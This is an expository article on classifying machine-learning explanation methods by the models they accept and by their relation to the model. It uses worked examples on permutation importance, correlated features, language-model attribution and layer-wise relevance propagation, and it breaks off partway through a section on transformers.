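# Classifying explanation methods by the models they accept and by how they attach to them

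## Two ways of classifying explanation methods

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and returns something meant to help people understand it, such as a ranking of its inputs or a short list of rules. Two ways of classifying these methods consider how they relate to the model. The first is by the kind of model a method accepts. Some methods work on any model, some need a differentiable model, and some work on only one architecture. The second is by how the method attaches to the model, which can be as a formula derived from the model's equations, an operation performed on the finished model, a second model that imitates the first, or a part of the model itself. The first classification has roots in the 1990s. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey by Xuhong Li, Haoyi Xiong and colleagues, most of them at Baidu Research, introduced the second and combined the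 two.

The target model is the trained model whose behaviour needs explaining. Suppose a bank trains a neural network on its past loans. The network takes an applicant's income, debts and missed payments and returns a probability of default. The bank can print out the network's weights, but an applicant can't learn why the bank refused a loan from a few million numbers. An explanation method (Li and colleagues say "interpretation algorithm") has to supply something shorter. Very often that is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as income or missed payments, contributed to the output.

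Any attribution method has to divide the joint effects of features among them, and methods differ in how they do it. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains how a recurrent neural network came to classify the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. The attribution gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", though neither word is positive on its own. Only the combination made the classification positive, but a list with one score per word can't score a pair, so each word received a share.

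Researchers also classify explanation methods in two other ways. The first is by whether they are post-hoc or ante-hoc. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model, while in ante-hoc explanation the developer restricts training to models that people can read, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls the ante-hoc kind interpretability by design and warns that the line between the two is blurry. Logistic regression, for example, counts as readable by design, but someone still has to process its coefficients after training to interpret them in terms of odds.

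The other distinction is scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why a bank refused one applicant, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as what matters across all applicants. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, note that many local explanations can be combined to describe the whole model, and that a person who understands the whole model can explain any one prediction. Li and colleagues observe that global feature importance for deep networks usually comes from aggregating local results.

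### Three dimensions, two of them about the model

Li and colleagues classify methods along three dimensions: representation, model type and relation. Representation is what the explanation consists of, which can be the importance of features, the model's responses to particular examples, the process by which the model reaches its decision, or the training data that shaped it. The two classifications above do not need this dimension.

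Explanation methods fall into three groups by model type. Model-agnostic methods treat the target model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. A common example is permutation feature importance. The bank shuffles the income column, so that applicants are assigned one another's incomes, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The procedure would be the same for a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a set of hand-written rules.

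Other methods require a differentiable model, meaning one whose output has a well-defined slope with respect to each input. Neural networks qualify, except at a few kinks where the slope changes abruptly. A common example of such a method is the gradient, which is the slope itself. It measures how steeply the probability of default falls with extra income at this applicant's income level. These methods don't apply to the clerk with the rulebook, whose decisions have no such slope.

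Model-specific methods apply only to certain architectures or model families. In a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, an analyst can add up how much each feature contributes at the points where the trees split. This method doesn't work on a neural network, which has no splits.

Many surveys use only two classes, model-agnostic and model-specific. Carrillo and colleagues do this, which puts gradient methods in the model-specific class alongside methods for decision trees. A middle class for methods that require a differentiable model is useful because gradient methods don't require a particular architecture. Li and colleagues describe the three classes as successively narrower. That is true within deep learning, their subject, but not outside it, since a random forest is a specific kind of model but isn't differentiable. A method's class always depends on what the method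 requires, so permutation importance remains model-agnostic even when the bank runs it on a neural network.

Relation has four options, and these are the newer part of the scheme.

A closed-form method derives a formula for the explanation from the target model's equations. Say the bank uses logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of default is a weighted sum of the inputs. If missed payments have weight b, we can tell from the equation, without running the model, that one more missed payment multiplies the odds by e^b. With b = 0.7, the odds roughly double.

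A dependence method builds new operations on top of the target model after training. For example, a bank might raise an applicant's income by 10%, run the network again and record the change in the output. The network produces both outputs, but raising the income and re-running the network are not part of the network itself.

In a proxy method, the explanation comes from reading a second model, which is either learned or derived. For example, a bank could train a small decision tree to reproduce a network's decisions on ten thousand applications, then show people the tree.

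In composition, a component of the model itself produces the explanation, and developers usually obtain that component during training. For example, the bank could instead train the small tree on the actual outcomes of past loans and use it to make the decisions. The path from the top of the tree to a leaf would then be both the decision and the reason for it. This tree could be identical to the proxy tree, but it would count as composition because no other model makes the decisions.

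Li and colleagues illustrate the four relations in a figure. They differ in where the explaining part sits. In composition it is inside the model, in dependence it is added on top of the finished model, and in proxy it stands beside the model as a substitute. Closed-form explanation hardly needs a separate part, because the formula only rearranges what the equations already contain.

The definitions are short and imprecise. *InterpretDL* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit that largely the same group published a year later, describes the categories differently. It defines a closed-form explanation as one mathematically equal to the model's output or to some intermediate output, which is stricter than the survey's definition. The e^b of the logistic regression fits the survey's wording because it follows from the model's equation, but it doesn't fit the toolkit's because the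 model never outputs it at any stage. The toolkit also replaces "dependence" with "derivation", for explanations that draw on additional theorems, intuitions or insights. This name is awkward because the survey also uses "derivation" for one of the two ways of getting a proxy.

The main reason to sort methods by their relation to the model is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. The survey uses the word "trustworthy" for an algorithm that properly reveals the rationale behind the model's decisions. Li and colleagues point out that an explanation method is typically a module outside the model, and so may give results that do not depend on the model at all. The size and source of that risk plausibly vary with the relation. The bank's proxy tree might agree with the network on nearly every application but use different features. A tree that makes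 the decisions itself cannot be unfaithful in this way, though its loan decisions may be worse.

### One function, four questions

A function small enough to check by hand makes the relations easier to compare. Let

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2

and let the prediction to explain be the one at (1, 1), where f = 3 + 2 = 5. Attribution methods often need a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. Here it is (0, 0), where f = 0. So there are 5 units of output to account for. The first term involves x1 alone. The second vanishes unless both inputs are present, which makes it a miniature of "not bad": a joint effect that no single input owns. Each relation leads to a different question about f.

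| Relation | Question about f at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Closed-form | What formula for each input's share follows from the expression 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2? |
| Dependence | How does the output change when someone alters x1 or x2 and evaluates f again, or how steep is f at this point? |
| Proxy | Which simpler function, say a·x1 + b·x2 + c, comes closest to f around (1, 1), and what are a and b? |
| Composition | Which parts of f, as its designer built it, already show how the 5 comes about? |

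The questions also differ in what a person must know about f to pursue them. Someone who could only enter two numbers and read off a third could still change an input and observe the result, or fit a simpler function to the results. The closed-form question requires the expression itself. The two operations in the dependence row also have different requirements, because re-evaluating f works on a black box, while taking its slope in the usual way requires f to be differentiable. The classification keeps two dimensions because a method's relation does not determine its model type.

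### How the older scheme ran them together

The question of what a method needs access to first came up in rule extraction, a line of research that tries to turn a trained neural network into if–then rules, such as "if the applicant has missed payments and has no steady income, then refuse." El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the first such method to 1988 and find many papers in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. By the mid-1990s there was enough work to need classifying, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed a taxonomy in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) call it ADT in a follow-up, *Truth will come to light*.

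The taxonomy has five criteria: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to get them, the portability of the method from one network to another, and translucency. Translucency, which has three values, is how much the method uses the network's internal structure. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, considers it the most important of the five, and later surveys mostly sorted methods by it.

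Decompositional methods work on the network unit by unit. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's SUBSET, from 1993, looks for combinations of inputs strong enough to switch a unit on. For example, suppose a unit has three on/off inputs, weighted 4, 3 and 1, and fires when the total passes 4.5. The first and second inputs together are enough (7), and so are the first and third (5), but the second and third are not (4). The unit therefore fires when the first input and at least one of the others are on. Once every unit has a rule, substituting the hidden units' rules into the output units' rules gives rules that run from inputs to outputs. The search is a problem because a unit with N inputs has 2^N subsets to consider, which is over a billion for thirty inputs.

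Pedagogical methods explain a network without examining its internal structure. The best known is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It uses the network as an oracle, submitting cases, recording the class the network assigns to each, and growing a decision tree from the results. Duch reports in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* that TREPAN considers more than a thousand cases before choosing each split, which is possible because the network can classify as many cases as needed.

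Eclectic methods combine the two. DEDEC, by Alan Tickle and colleagues, first analyzes the weights to find which inputs matter, then uses those inputs to learn rules from cases.

These classes are sensible, but each combines two properties. A "pedagogical" method has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and it learns its rules from scratch. A "decompositional" method has access to the weights and derives its rules from them, one unit at a time. The two properties in each class usually occur together, but they don't have to.

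Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis needs access to a network's weights, but its rules don't mention the hidden units. As Duch describes it, the method assigns a range of permitted values to every unit in the network, refines the ranges, and derives rules that lead directly from inputs to outputs. Al Iqbal adds that linear programming checks whether the constraints on the units are consistent, which requires the weights. He nevertheless lists the method as pedagogical, presumably because its rules skip the hidden units. His own method, HERETIC, is hard to classify for a different reason. It trains a separate decision tree for every unit and then joins the trees, so it needs full access to the network, as SUBSET does, and learns from examples, as TREPAN does. He correctly calls it eclectic, but that label fits DEDEC equally well, even though DEDEC works quite differently.

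Attempts to translate translucency into current vocabulary run into the same ambiguity. El Mekkaoui and colleagues liken it to the modern division into model-agnostic and model-specific methods, but a few pages later they relate that same division to portability, the 1995 criterion about whether a method depends on a particular network or training regime. Both comparisons are reasonable. The second also shows that the 1995 taxonomy covered model type, so the complaint about bundling applies only to translucency, not to the whole scheme, although translucency was the part that people kept using.

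The pedagogical idea of treating the model as a black box later spread beyond rule extraction. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) calls the pedagogical approach inherently model-agnostic and counts work by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues among its recent examples. In their 2016 position paper, Ribeiro and colleagues made the general case for leaving the model as complex as the task requires and keeping the explanation separate from it.

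Ribeiro and colleagues argue for keeping the explanation separate from the model largely because this leaves more freedom in choosing both. A model that judges the sentiment of sentences well has to handle a huge vocabulary and effects like negation, and they doubt that any rule list or tree short enough to read could do it. They also note that people want different things from an explanation, citing one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. With a separate explanation, the bank can give each audience its own version without retraining the model. It can explain in words a model that internally uses only long vectors of numbers, and it can replace the model without teaching its staff a new kind of explanation. It can also compare two competing models in the same terms. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a black box may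 be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation, and that there is little reason to avoid a readable model when it is just as accurate.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe three ways a model-agnostic method can work. It can learn an interpretable model from the black box's predictions, as Craven and Shavlik did. It can perturb the inputs and observe how the black box's output changes. Or it can do both, as Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME does. In the vocabulary of 2021, learning an interpretable model is a proxy relation and perturbing the inputs is a dependence relation. Black-box access therefore doesn't determine the relation. The term "pedagogical" doesn't cover a method that only perturbs inputs, because it implies that the black box teaches a second model.

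Li and colleagues classify methods separately by model type, which is what a method needs to see, and by relation, which is how the explanation arises. TREPAN and re-running the bank's network with a higher income are both model-agnostic, but TREPAN is a proxy and re-running the network is a dependence method. Li and colleagues call the two dimensions orthogonal, which would allow all twelve pairings of three model types with four relations, but their table of methods includes no model-agnostic composition.

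Separating the two properties that the 1995 scheme combined loses one of its distinctions. Every rule-extraction method produces a set of rules that stands in for the network, and the survey counts such a stand-in as a proxy whether it is learned or derived. All three of the 1995 classes therefore fall under proxy. SUBSET and TREPAN still differ in model type, since only SUBSET has to see the weights. But SUBSET and HERETIC, which the 1995 scheme put in different classes, are now classified identically because both need a neural network and both produce a proxy. This is despite the fact that SUBSET calculates its rules from the weights, while HERETIC learns them from examples.

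## Model-agnostic methods and what black-box access assumes

Li and colleagues define a model-agnostic method as one that treats the target model as a black box. Other researchers use the term to mean that a method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, that it works on every type of model, or that one run of it can serve many models at once.

Surveys often merge two meanings of "model-agnostic". Carrillo and colleagues write that agnostic methods apply to any model and have no access to its internal structure, as if the two always went together. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of interpretability in language processing, define agnostic methods by their access to inputs and outputs, and add that the same method can apply to any model "simultaneously".

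Diagnostic sets are the clearest example of that last meaning. A diagnostic set is a fixed collection of test cases, such as pairs of sentences that differ only in a person's gender. Researchers can write one before the models it will test exist. Some diagnostic sets do depend on a particular model, however. Calderon and Reichart mention one that Gekhman and colleagues assembled from examples outside one language model's knowledge, so a model with different knowledge would need a different set.

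Definitions of "model-agnostic" differ so much that Calderon and Reichart list LIME, short for "Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations", as model-specific. LIME fits a simple model to the target's outputs on inputs close to a single case, and they presumably classify it this way because each target needs its own fitted model. They count methods that only alter the input as agnostic, since an analyst can send the same altered inputs to many models. But an analyst could also reuse LIME's altered inputs, so the distinction is weak.

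A model-agnostic method can also require more than black-box access. In leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the bank deletes the income column, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. This works with any learning algorithm, and Carrillo and colleagues list LOCO as agnostic. But someone who can only query the finished network can't use it, because it requires training a new model.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) explains a language model using only the text it returns. The method needs very little access, but it only works on models that take sentences as input and return sentences, and it requires training a new explainer for each target model.

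### Levels of access

Even when an analyst can see only a model's inputs and outputs, the kind of output varies between systems. A lending system might return a probability of default or only the word "refuse". The table lists what an analyst may need from a model, with methods that require each item.

| What the analyst needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Text or a class label | TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from the classes a network assigns |
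| Numerical scores | LIME in its usual form; raising an income by 10% and recording the change in probability |
| Gradients | Measuring how steeply the output changes with each input |
| Weights and activations | SUBSET, which searches a unit's weights for combinations that switch it on |
| The training run, to watch or repeat | Forgetting events; LOCO |

These levels aren't strictly cumulative. Someone who downloads a published network has its weights and can compute gradients, but usually has no record of its training. LOCO requires retraining but doesn't use the weights. Data is a separate requirement. Permutation importance needs only predictions from the model, but it measures error, so the bank must also have past loans with known outcomes.

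Commercial interfaces often provide only the access described in the first or second row. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, notes that gradients are unavailable behind these interfaces and on servers that run quantized models, whose weights have reduced precision. The usual alternative is to mask parts of the input and measure how much a predicted probability shifts. This works without access to the weights but still requires numerical scores.

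Training-dynamics methods are the hardest to classify. They explain the training data by recording how the model's predictions for each example change during training. A forgetting event occurs when the model classifies an example correctly at one step and wrongly at the next. Dataset cartography measures each example's confidence, which is the average probability the model gave the true label over the training run, and its variability, which is the standard deviation of that probability.

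Suppose the bank's network makes four passes over its past loans. For one loan, the probability of the true outcome is 0.9 after every pass. Its confidence (the mean) is 0.9 and its variability (the standard deviation) is 0, so it is easy to learn. For another, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Its confidence is 0.5 and its variability is 0.3, so it is ambiguous. It also has one forgetting event, because the network's prediction changed from right to wrong between the second and third passes. A loan that stays at 0.1 is hard to learn. A related method, AUM, helps find wrong labels by averaging, over the passes, the gap between the score of the labelled class and the highest score of any other class.

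Li and colleagues classify all of these methods as model-agnostic, and the calculations do use only predictions and are the same for any network architecture. But they need predictions from throughout training, which the finished network can't provide. If it gives a loan a probability of 0.8, that figure doesn't show whether the probability held steady or swung back and forth during training. The methods also don't work on every type of model, since a hand-written rulebook never goes through training passes. The survey's other label for them, "dependence", fits badly too, because Li and colleagues define dependence methods as building new operations on the model after training. More accurately, these methods need black-box access to a series of models, one for each moment of the training run.

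### What a query-only method takes for granted

A method that only queries a finished model doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it does make assumptions about the model and the data.

Black-box access assumes that running many queries is practical. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, point out that LIME by default uses thousands of altered inputs, regardless of how many parts the input has. For a document of twenty sentences, removing one sentence at a time takes twenty queries beyond the original. An exact calculation of Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over all groups of the other parts, would take about a million (2^20). Analysts therefore sample the groups, and Carrillo and colleagues warn that the explanation then varies with the sample.

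Black-box access also usually assumes a numerical output. For example, f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 equals 5 at (1, 1). Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 5, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 2. If the system only returns "high" when f is at least 4 and "low" otherwise, either change turns "high" into "low", so the two inputs look equally important. If the threshold is 2 instead, setting x2 to 0 doesn't change the output, so x2 looks irrelevant.

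Another assumption is that an analyst can switch features off. Many models don't accept a blank, so the analyst has to substitute a baseline value, and the choice of baseline affects the explanation. In a bank's model, for instance, an income of zero is strong evidence against the applicant rather than a sign that the income is unknown. In the example, if the analyst chooses 1 as the baseline for x2, setting x2 to that baseline leaves the output at 5, so x2 gets no credit.

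### Correlated features

Permutation importance doesn't require choosing a baseline, because it borrows values from other applicants, but those values may not fit the applicant's other features. If the bank shuffles ages, some 22-year-olds will have thirty years of work experience. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

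Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation where they knew how much each feature affected the outcome. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a weight of 1, feature 6 had no effect, and features 7 to 10 had weights of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The features were independent, except that in one version features 1 and 2 had a correlation parameter of 0.9. They generated 2,000 observations, trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over repeated simulations (50 according to the text, 10 according to a figure caption).

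With independent features, all three models produced the correct order. With the correlation, the linear model still did, but the forest and the neural network ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a larger one. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, which is a very common combination.

A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on feature 1, and feature 2 was correlated with feature 1 but irrelevant. Where there was data, the forest's predictions mostly followed feature 1. Where there was none, such as where feature 1 was high and feature 2 was low, each tree predicted the average of a distant group of observations, and its splits on feature 2 partly determined which group. Shuffling feature 2 moved many points into these empty regions, so the predictions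 changed and the irrelevant feature looked important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that predictions in the empty regions varied widely from one trained network to the next.

The usual remedy is to sample from the conditional distribution. Instead of giving an applicant a random person's age, the bank draws an age from people with similar work histories, so the altered applicants stay realistic. The bank must then know how age depends on the other features, which usually means fitting another model. Hooker and Mentch accept this and note that all the alternatives they consider take more computation than shuffling.

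Conditional sampling also changes what the score measures. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show this for a linear model in which two of three features have correlation ρ. The conditional importance of a correlated feature with weight β is proportional to β²(1 − ρ²). If ρ = 0.9, the correlated features have weight 1 and the independent one has weight 0.5, their scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.25, so the independent feature ranks first despite having half the weight of the others.

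Conditional Shapley values can also give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the model uses only one of the two correlated features. Averaging the squared Shapley values over the data gives β²(1 − 3ρ²/4) for the feature it uses and β²ρ²/4 for the one it ignores. At ρ = 0.9 and β = 1, these are about 0.39 and 0.20, so the ignored feature gets about half as much credit as the used one.

Hooker and Mentch think the shrinkage is to be expected, since one correlated feature can make up for the loss of the other. Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a problem as extrapolation. Which of them is right depends on the question. A low score is correct if the bank wants to know how much accuracy it would lose without age, because work history carries most of the same information, but it is misleading if the bank wants to know how strongly the network responds to age.

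The shrinkage also makes extrapolation harder to diagnose. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for distorted importance scores, describes a simulation in which two correlated features score much higher under ordinary shuffling than under conditional shuffling, and attributes the difference to extrapolation. But by Zhu and Apley's formula, a linear model that extrapolates perfectly would also show a large gap, so the gap alone can't establish which score is wrong.

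Zhu and Apley's solution is to make only small changes. To score age, the analyst takes applicants aged, say, 30 to 32, sets each one's age to 30 and then to 32, and records the difference in the prediction. Adding up these differences across successive ranges gives the effect of age, and every query stays close to a real applicant. In the linear example, the three scores would be 1, 1 and 0.25, matching the squared weights. In Zhu and Apley's simulations, the method agreed with ordinary permutation when the model extrapolated well and gave more reliable rankings when it didn't. The method needs a sample of real inputs, which someone testing a vendor's model may not have.

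Explanations can be misleading because of unintended extrapolation, but people can also make them misleading on purpose. Li and colleagues note that attackers have targeted explanations as well as models.

### Models that return text

Language models make most of these assumptions harder to satisfy. Their output is text, so there is no number to track, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Prompts can be long, queries cost money, and deleting a word may leave a sentence that nobody would write.

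Monteiro Paes and colleagues supply the missing number with scalarizers, functions that turn a text output into a number. If the model provides probabilities, the scalarizer computes the average log-probability of the original answer after each change to the prompt. If the model returns only text, the scalarizer measures how similar the new answer is to the original, for example by comparing vectors that another model produces from the two answers. To save queries, the method scores whole sentences first, then breaks only the important ones into phrases or words.

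In tests on summarization, some of the text-only scalarizers produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities. This is encouraging for people who only have access to a model's text, although human judges saw differences between some scalarizers that had looked alike in the automatic tests. A text-only explanation also depends on how the auxiliary model measures similarity. Researchers use probabilities when they can get them. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied the same framework to three open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and chose the probability scalarizer.

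Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, address the randomness in a model's answers. Their method replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, which keeps the prompt fairly natural. It collects many answers to both versions of the prompt and converts them into vectors. It then checks whether answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers by more than the original answers differ from one another. But the number of queries grows quickly. For a prompt of 50 words, with three neighbours per word and 20 answers per version, including the original, the analyst needs 3,020 answers.

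Rauba and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt by importance. The highest rank correlation between two models was 0.44, and several were near zero. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of relatively close agreement, but the correlation for that pair is 0.14. Some of the disagreement may be noise. In their clinical example, none of the five top-ranked words changed the answers by a statistically significant amount, and a ranking of effects that small would be unstable for any model.

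Rezaee and colleagues query the target model only while preparing and training their explainer, not when using it. They collect prompts and responses from the target and train a network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. That network then helps to train the explainer, which picks out the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the response. Because prompts with missing sentences differ from the complete prompts used in training, the researchers also send some incomplete prompts to the target during training and learn from its responses. They describe the results as observational, not causal. The explainer finds prompt sentences that tend to go with a response, but it doesn't test whether removing them would change that particular response.

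Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, call their method model-agnostic because it doesn't depend on how the model computes its probabilities. It does need those probabilities for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which are easy to get when the model runs locally but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. The score for a prompt token is

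log [ P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unspecified) ].

The method treats a token as unspecified by averaging over every token that could have stood in that position, not by deleting it. It weights each one by its probability under the model, given the rest of the prompt. This is conditional sampling, but the analyst doesn't have to fit another model here because the language model provides the distribution.

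The score also has the same drawback as other uses of conditional sampling. A predictable token scores close to zero even when the response depends on it heavily. Suppose a response has probability 0.5 with the original token and 0.01 with any other. If the original token has probability 0.1 given the rest of the prompt, the denominator is 0.059 and the score is about 2.1. If that probability is 0.99, the denominator is 0.495 and the score is about 0.01, although the response depends on the token just as much.

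### Comparison and its limits

Model-agnostic methods let people run the same analysis on very different models. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, alters prompts and fits a simple model to the resulting changes. This allows each word's influence to be compared across GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5, which come from different companies. Calderon and Reichart suggest that developers could rank candidate models by gender bias in this way, and that regulators could check whether models meet a standard. Neither would need access to the models' weights.

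Model-agnostic methods can't reveal the mechanism inside the model. One program might compute f as 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2, and another as x1·(3 + 2·x2). They perform different steps but return the same output for every input, so no number of queries can tell them apart. Many users may not mind. Calderon and Reichart analysed about 2,000 papers and found that people who don't develop language models show less interest in the models' internal components than developers do. But a developer who wants to correct a false fact by editing the part of the network that stores it must first find that part, which requires access to the weights and activations.

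## Methods for differentiable models and for specific architectures

With black-box access, an analyst has to change a network's inputs one at a time to find out how it responds to each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so this takes 150,528 queries on top of the original. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that perturbing features one by one can take hours for a single image. If the network is differentiable and the analyst has access to its gradients, a single backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every input. The pass moves back from the output through the layers, multiplying slopes as it goes, and the result at each layer is reused for all the inputs below it. Some gradient methods need several backward passes, but the number doesn't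 grow with the number of features.

For f = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 at (1, 1), the slope is 3 + 2·x2 = 5 for x1 and 2·x1 = 2 for x2. These match the drops in output from setting each input to 0, but only because f is a straight line in either input when the other stays fixed. Most networks lack this property, so their slopes describe only very small changes. Ancona and colleagues concede that scores from a backward pass are hard to relate to actual changes in the output. In an extreme example from *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), a small network outputs 0.5 at the baseline and 0.1 at another input, yet both slopes at that other input are zero because the unit between the inputs and the output is switched off there.

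Gradients don't show which features a decision tree uses, because the tree's output is constant except where it jumps. Suppose a tree refuses every applicant with an income below 30,000. The gradient with respect to income is zero at both 5,000 and 29,999, and it is undefined at 30,000, where the decision changes. A random forest averages many trees, so its gradient is also zero except at the jumps. Methods for trees, such as TreeSHAP, therefore use the splits instead.

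### Fewer models, more methods

In the 2021 draft of their survey, Li and colleagues call the differentiable option a subset of the model-agnostic one and add that it contains only algorithms for differentiable models. This is right about models, since differentiable models are a subset of all models, but wrong about algorithms, since a method that reads gradients doesn't treat the model as a black box. In the final version, which is clearer, Li and colleagues write that model-agnostic algorithms "also cover this subset", so the subset has to be one of models.

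A stricter requirement excludes some models, but the models that meet it also accept every method with a looser requirement. The bank's hand-written rulebook accepts only model-agnostic methods. An ordinary neural network also accepts gradient methods. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, may also accept class activation maps, which use the structure of its last layers. A random forest is an exception, because it accepts model-agnostic methods and methods built for its architecture but has no useful gradients.

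### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is hard to place in this scheme. Li and colleagues classify it under differentiable models, but it needs the network's weights and activations, and a rule for each type of layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to show how much each pixel contributes to an image classifier's decision. The paper covers kernel-based classifiers, an older family of models, as well as neural networks.

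LRP treats the output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back from layer to layer, keeping the total constant:

f(x) = Σ R^(L) = … = Σ R^(2) = Σ R^(1)

Here R^(l) stands for the relevance scores of the units in layer l, and layer 1 is the input. This conservation equation fixes the total but not how to divide it. The basic rule, known as the ε-rule, divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what the units below contributed:

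R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij / (z_j + ε)] · R_j

In this rule, x_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight from unit i to unit j, and z_j is the total input to unit j, including any constant term (bias). The small number ε takes the sign of z_j and prevents division by zero. A bias receives its own share of the relevance, which is not propagated further.

An example network has two inputs, x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and two hidden ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its total input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

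- Hidden unit a receives x1 + 2·x2 = 4.
- Hidden unit b receives 2·x1 − x2 = 3.
- The output is 3·a + b = 15.

The output's relevance is 15. Unit a contributed 12 and unit b contributed 3, so they receive those amounts. Each input contributed half of a's total, so each gets 6 from a. Of b's total of 3, x1 contributed 4 and x2 contributed −1, so they get those amounts from b. The final scores are 10 for x1 and 5 for x2, which add up to 15.

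A much simpler method, gradient × input, gives the same scores. It multiplies each input's slope by the input's value. The slope for x1 is 3·1 + 1·2 = 5, and the slope for x2 is 3·2 + 1·(−1) = 5. Multiplying these slopes by the input values, 2 and 1, gives scores of 10 and 5.

Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this holds for any network with only ReLU nonlinearities, provided that the denominators include the biases and ε is negligible. The relevance that input i receives from output k through hidden unit j is

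(x_i·w_ij / z_j) · (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k

where a_j is the activation of unit j. If the ReLU is active, a_j equals z_j and the two cancel. The output's relevance R_k equals z_k, so those cancel as well. What remains is x_i·w_ij·w_jk, the input times the slope along that path. If the ReLU is inactive, neither method passes anything through it.

Ancona and colleagues generalized the result by showing that, for any activation function h, the ε-rule amounts to gradient × input with the slope of h replaced by the ratio h(z)/z. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. But for a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, the slope at z = 0.01 is about 0.25, while the ratio is about 0.50/0.01 = 50. In their experiments with sigmoid and softplus activations, the ε-rule concentrated the scores on a few features and failed to give meaningful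 attributions.

On a plain ReLU network, an analyst who knows every weight and applies LRP layer by layer learns nothing that gradients wouldn't have shown. On other networks of this kind, Ancona and colleagues could still compute the ε-rule with standard gradient software by overriding the slope of each activation function. This supports Li and colleagues in classifying LRP as a method for differentiable models, at least for the networks that were common when Bach and colleagues proposed it.

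### New rules for transformers

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have layers that the ε-rule doesn't handle well. A transformer represents each token as a vector, and its attention layers mix information between tokens:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d), O = A·V

The network computes the matrices Q, K and V from the tokens, and d is a fixed size. Each row of A contains weights that add up to 1, and each row of the output O is a weighted average of the rows of V. Unlike the weights of an ordinary layer, the weights in A depend on the input, so a rule must divide the relevance between A and V. Normalization layers raise a similar problem, because they divide each vector by a number computed from that vector.

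Early attempts avoided some of these difficulties. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, skipping the feed-forward blocks between them. In 2022, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which treats A and the normalizing number as constants, so all the relevance passes through V.

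Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that also pass relevance through A:

- For a product of two computed numbers, each factor receives half of the relevance. This is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero.
- For softmax, input i receives x_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j), where s_i is the i-th output and the R values on the right are the outputs' relevances. Softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every score is zero, so the rule lets an implicit bias absorb some relevance.
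- For normalization, relevance passes through unchanged, as in CP-LRP. A straightforward linear approximation would lose almost all of it to the bias.

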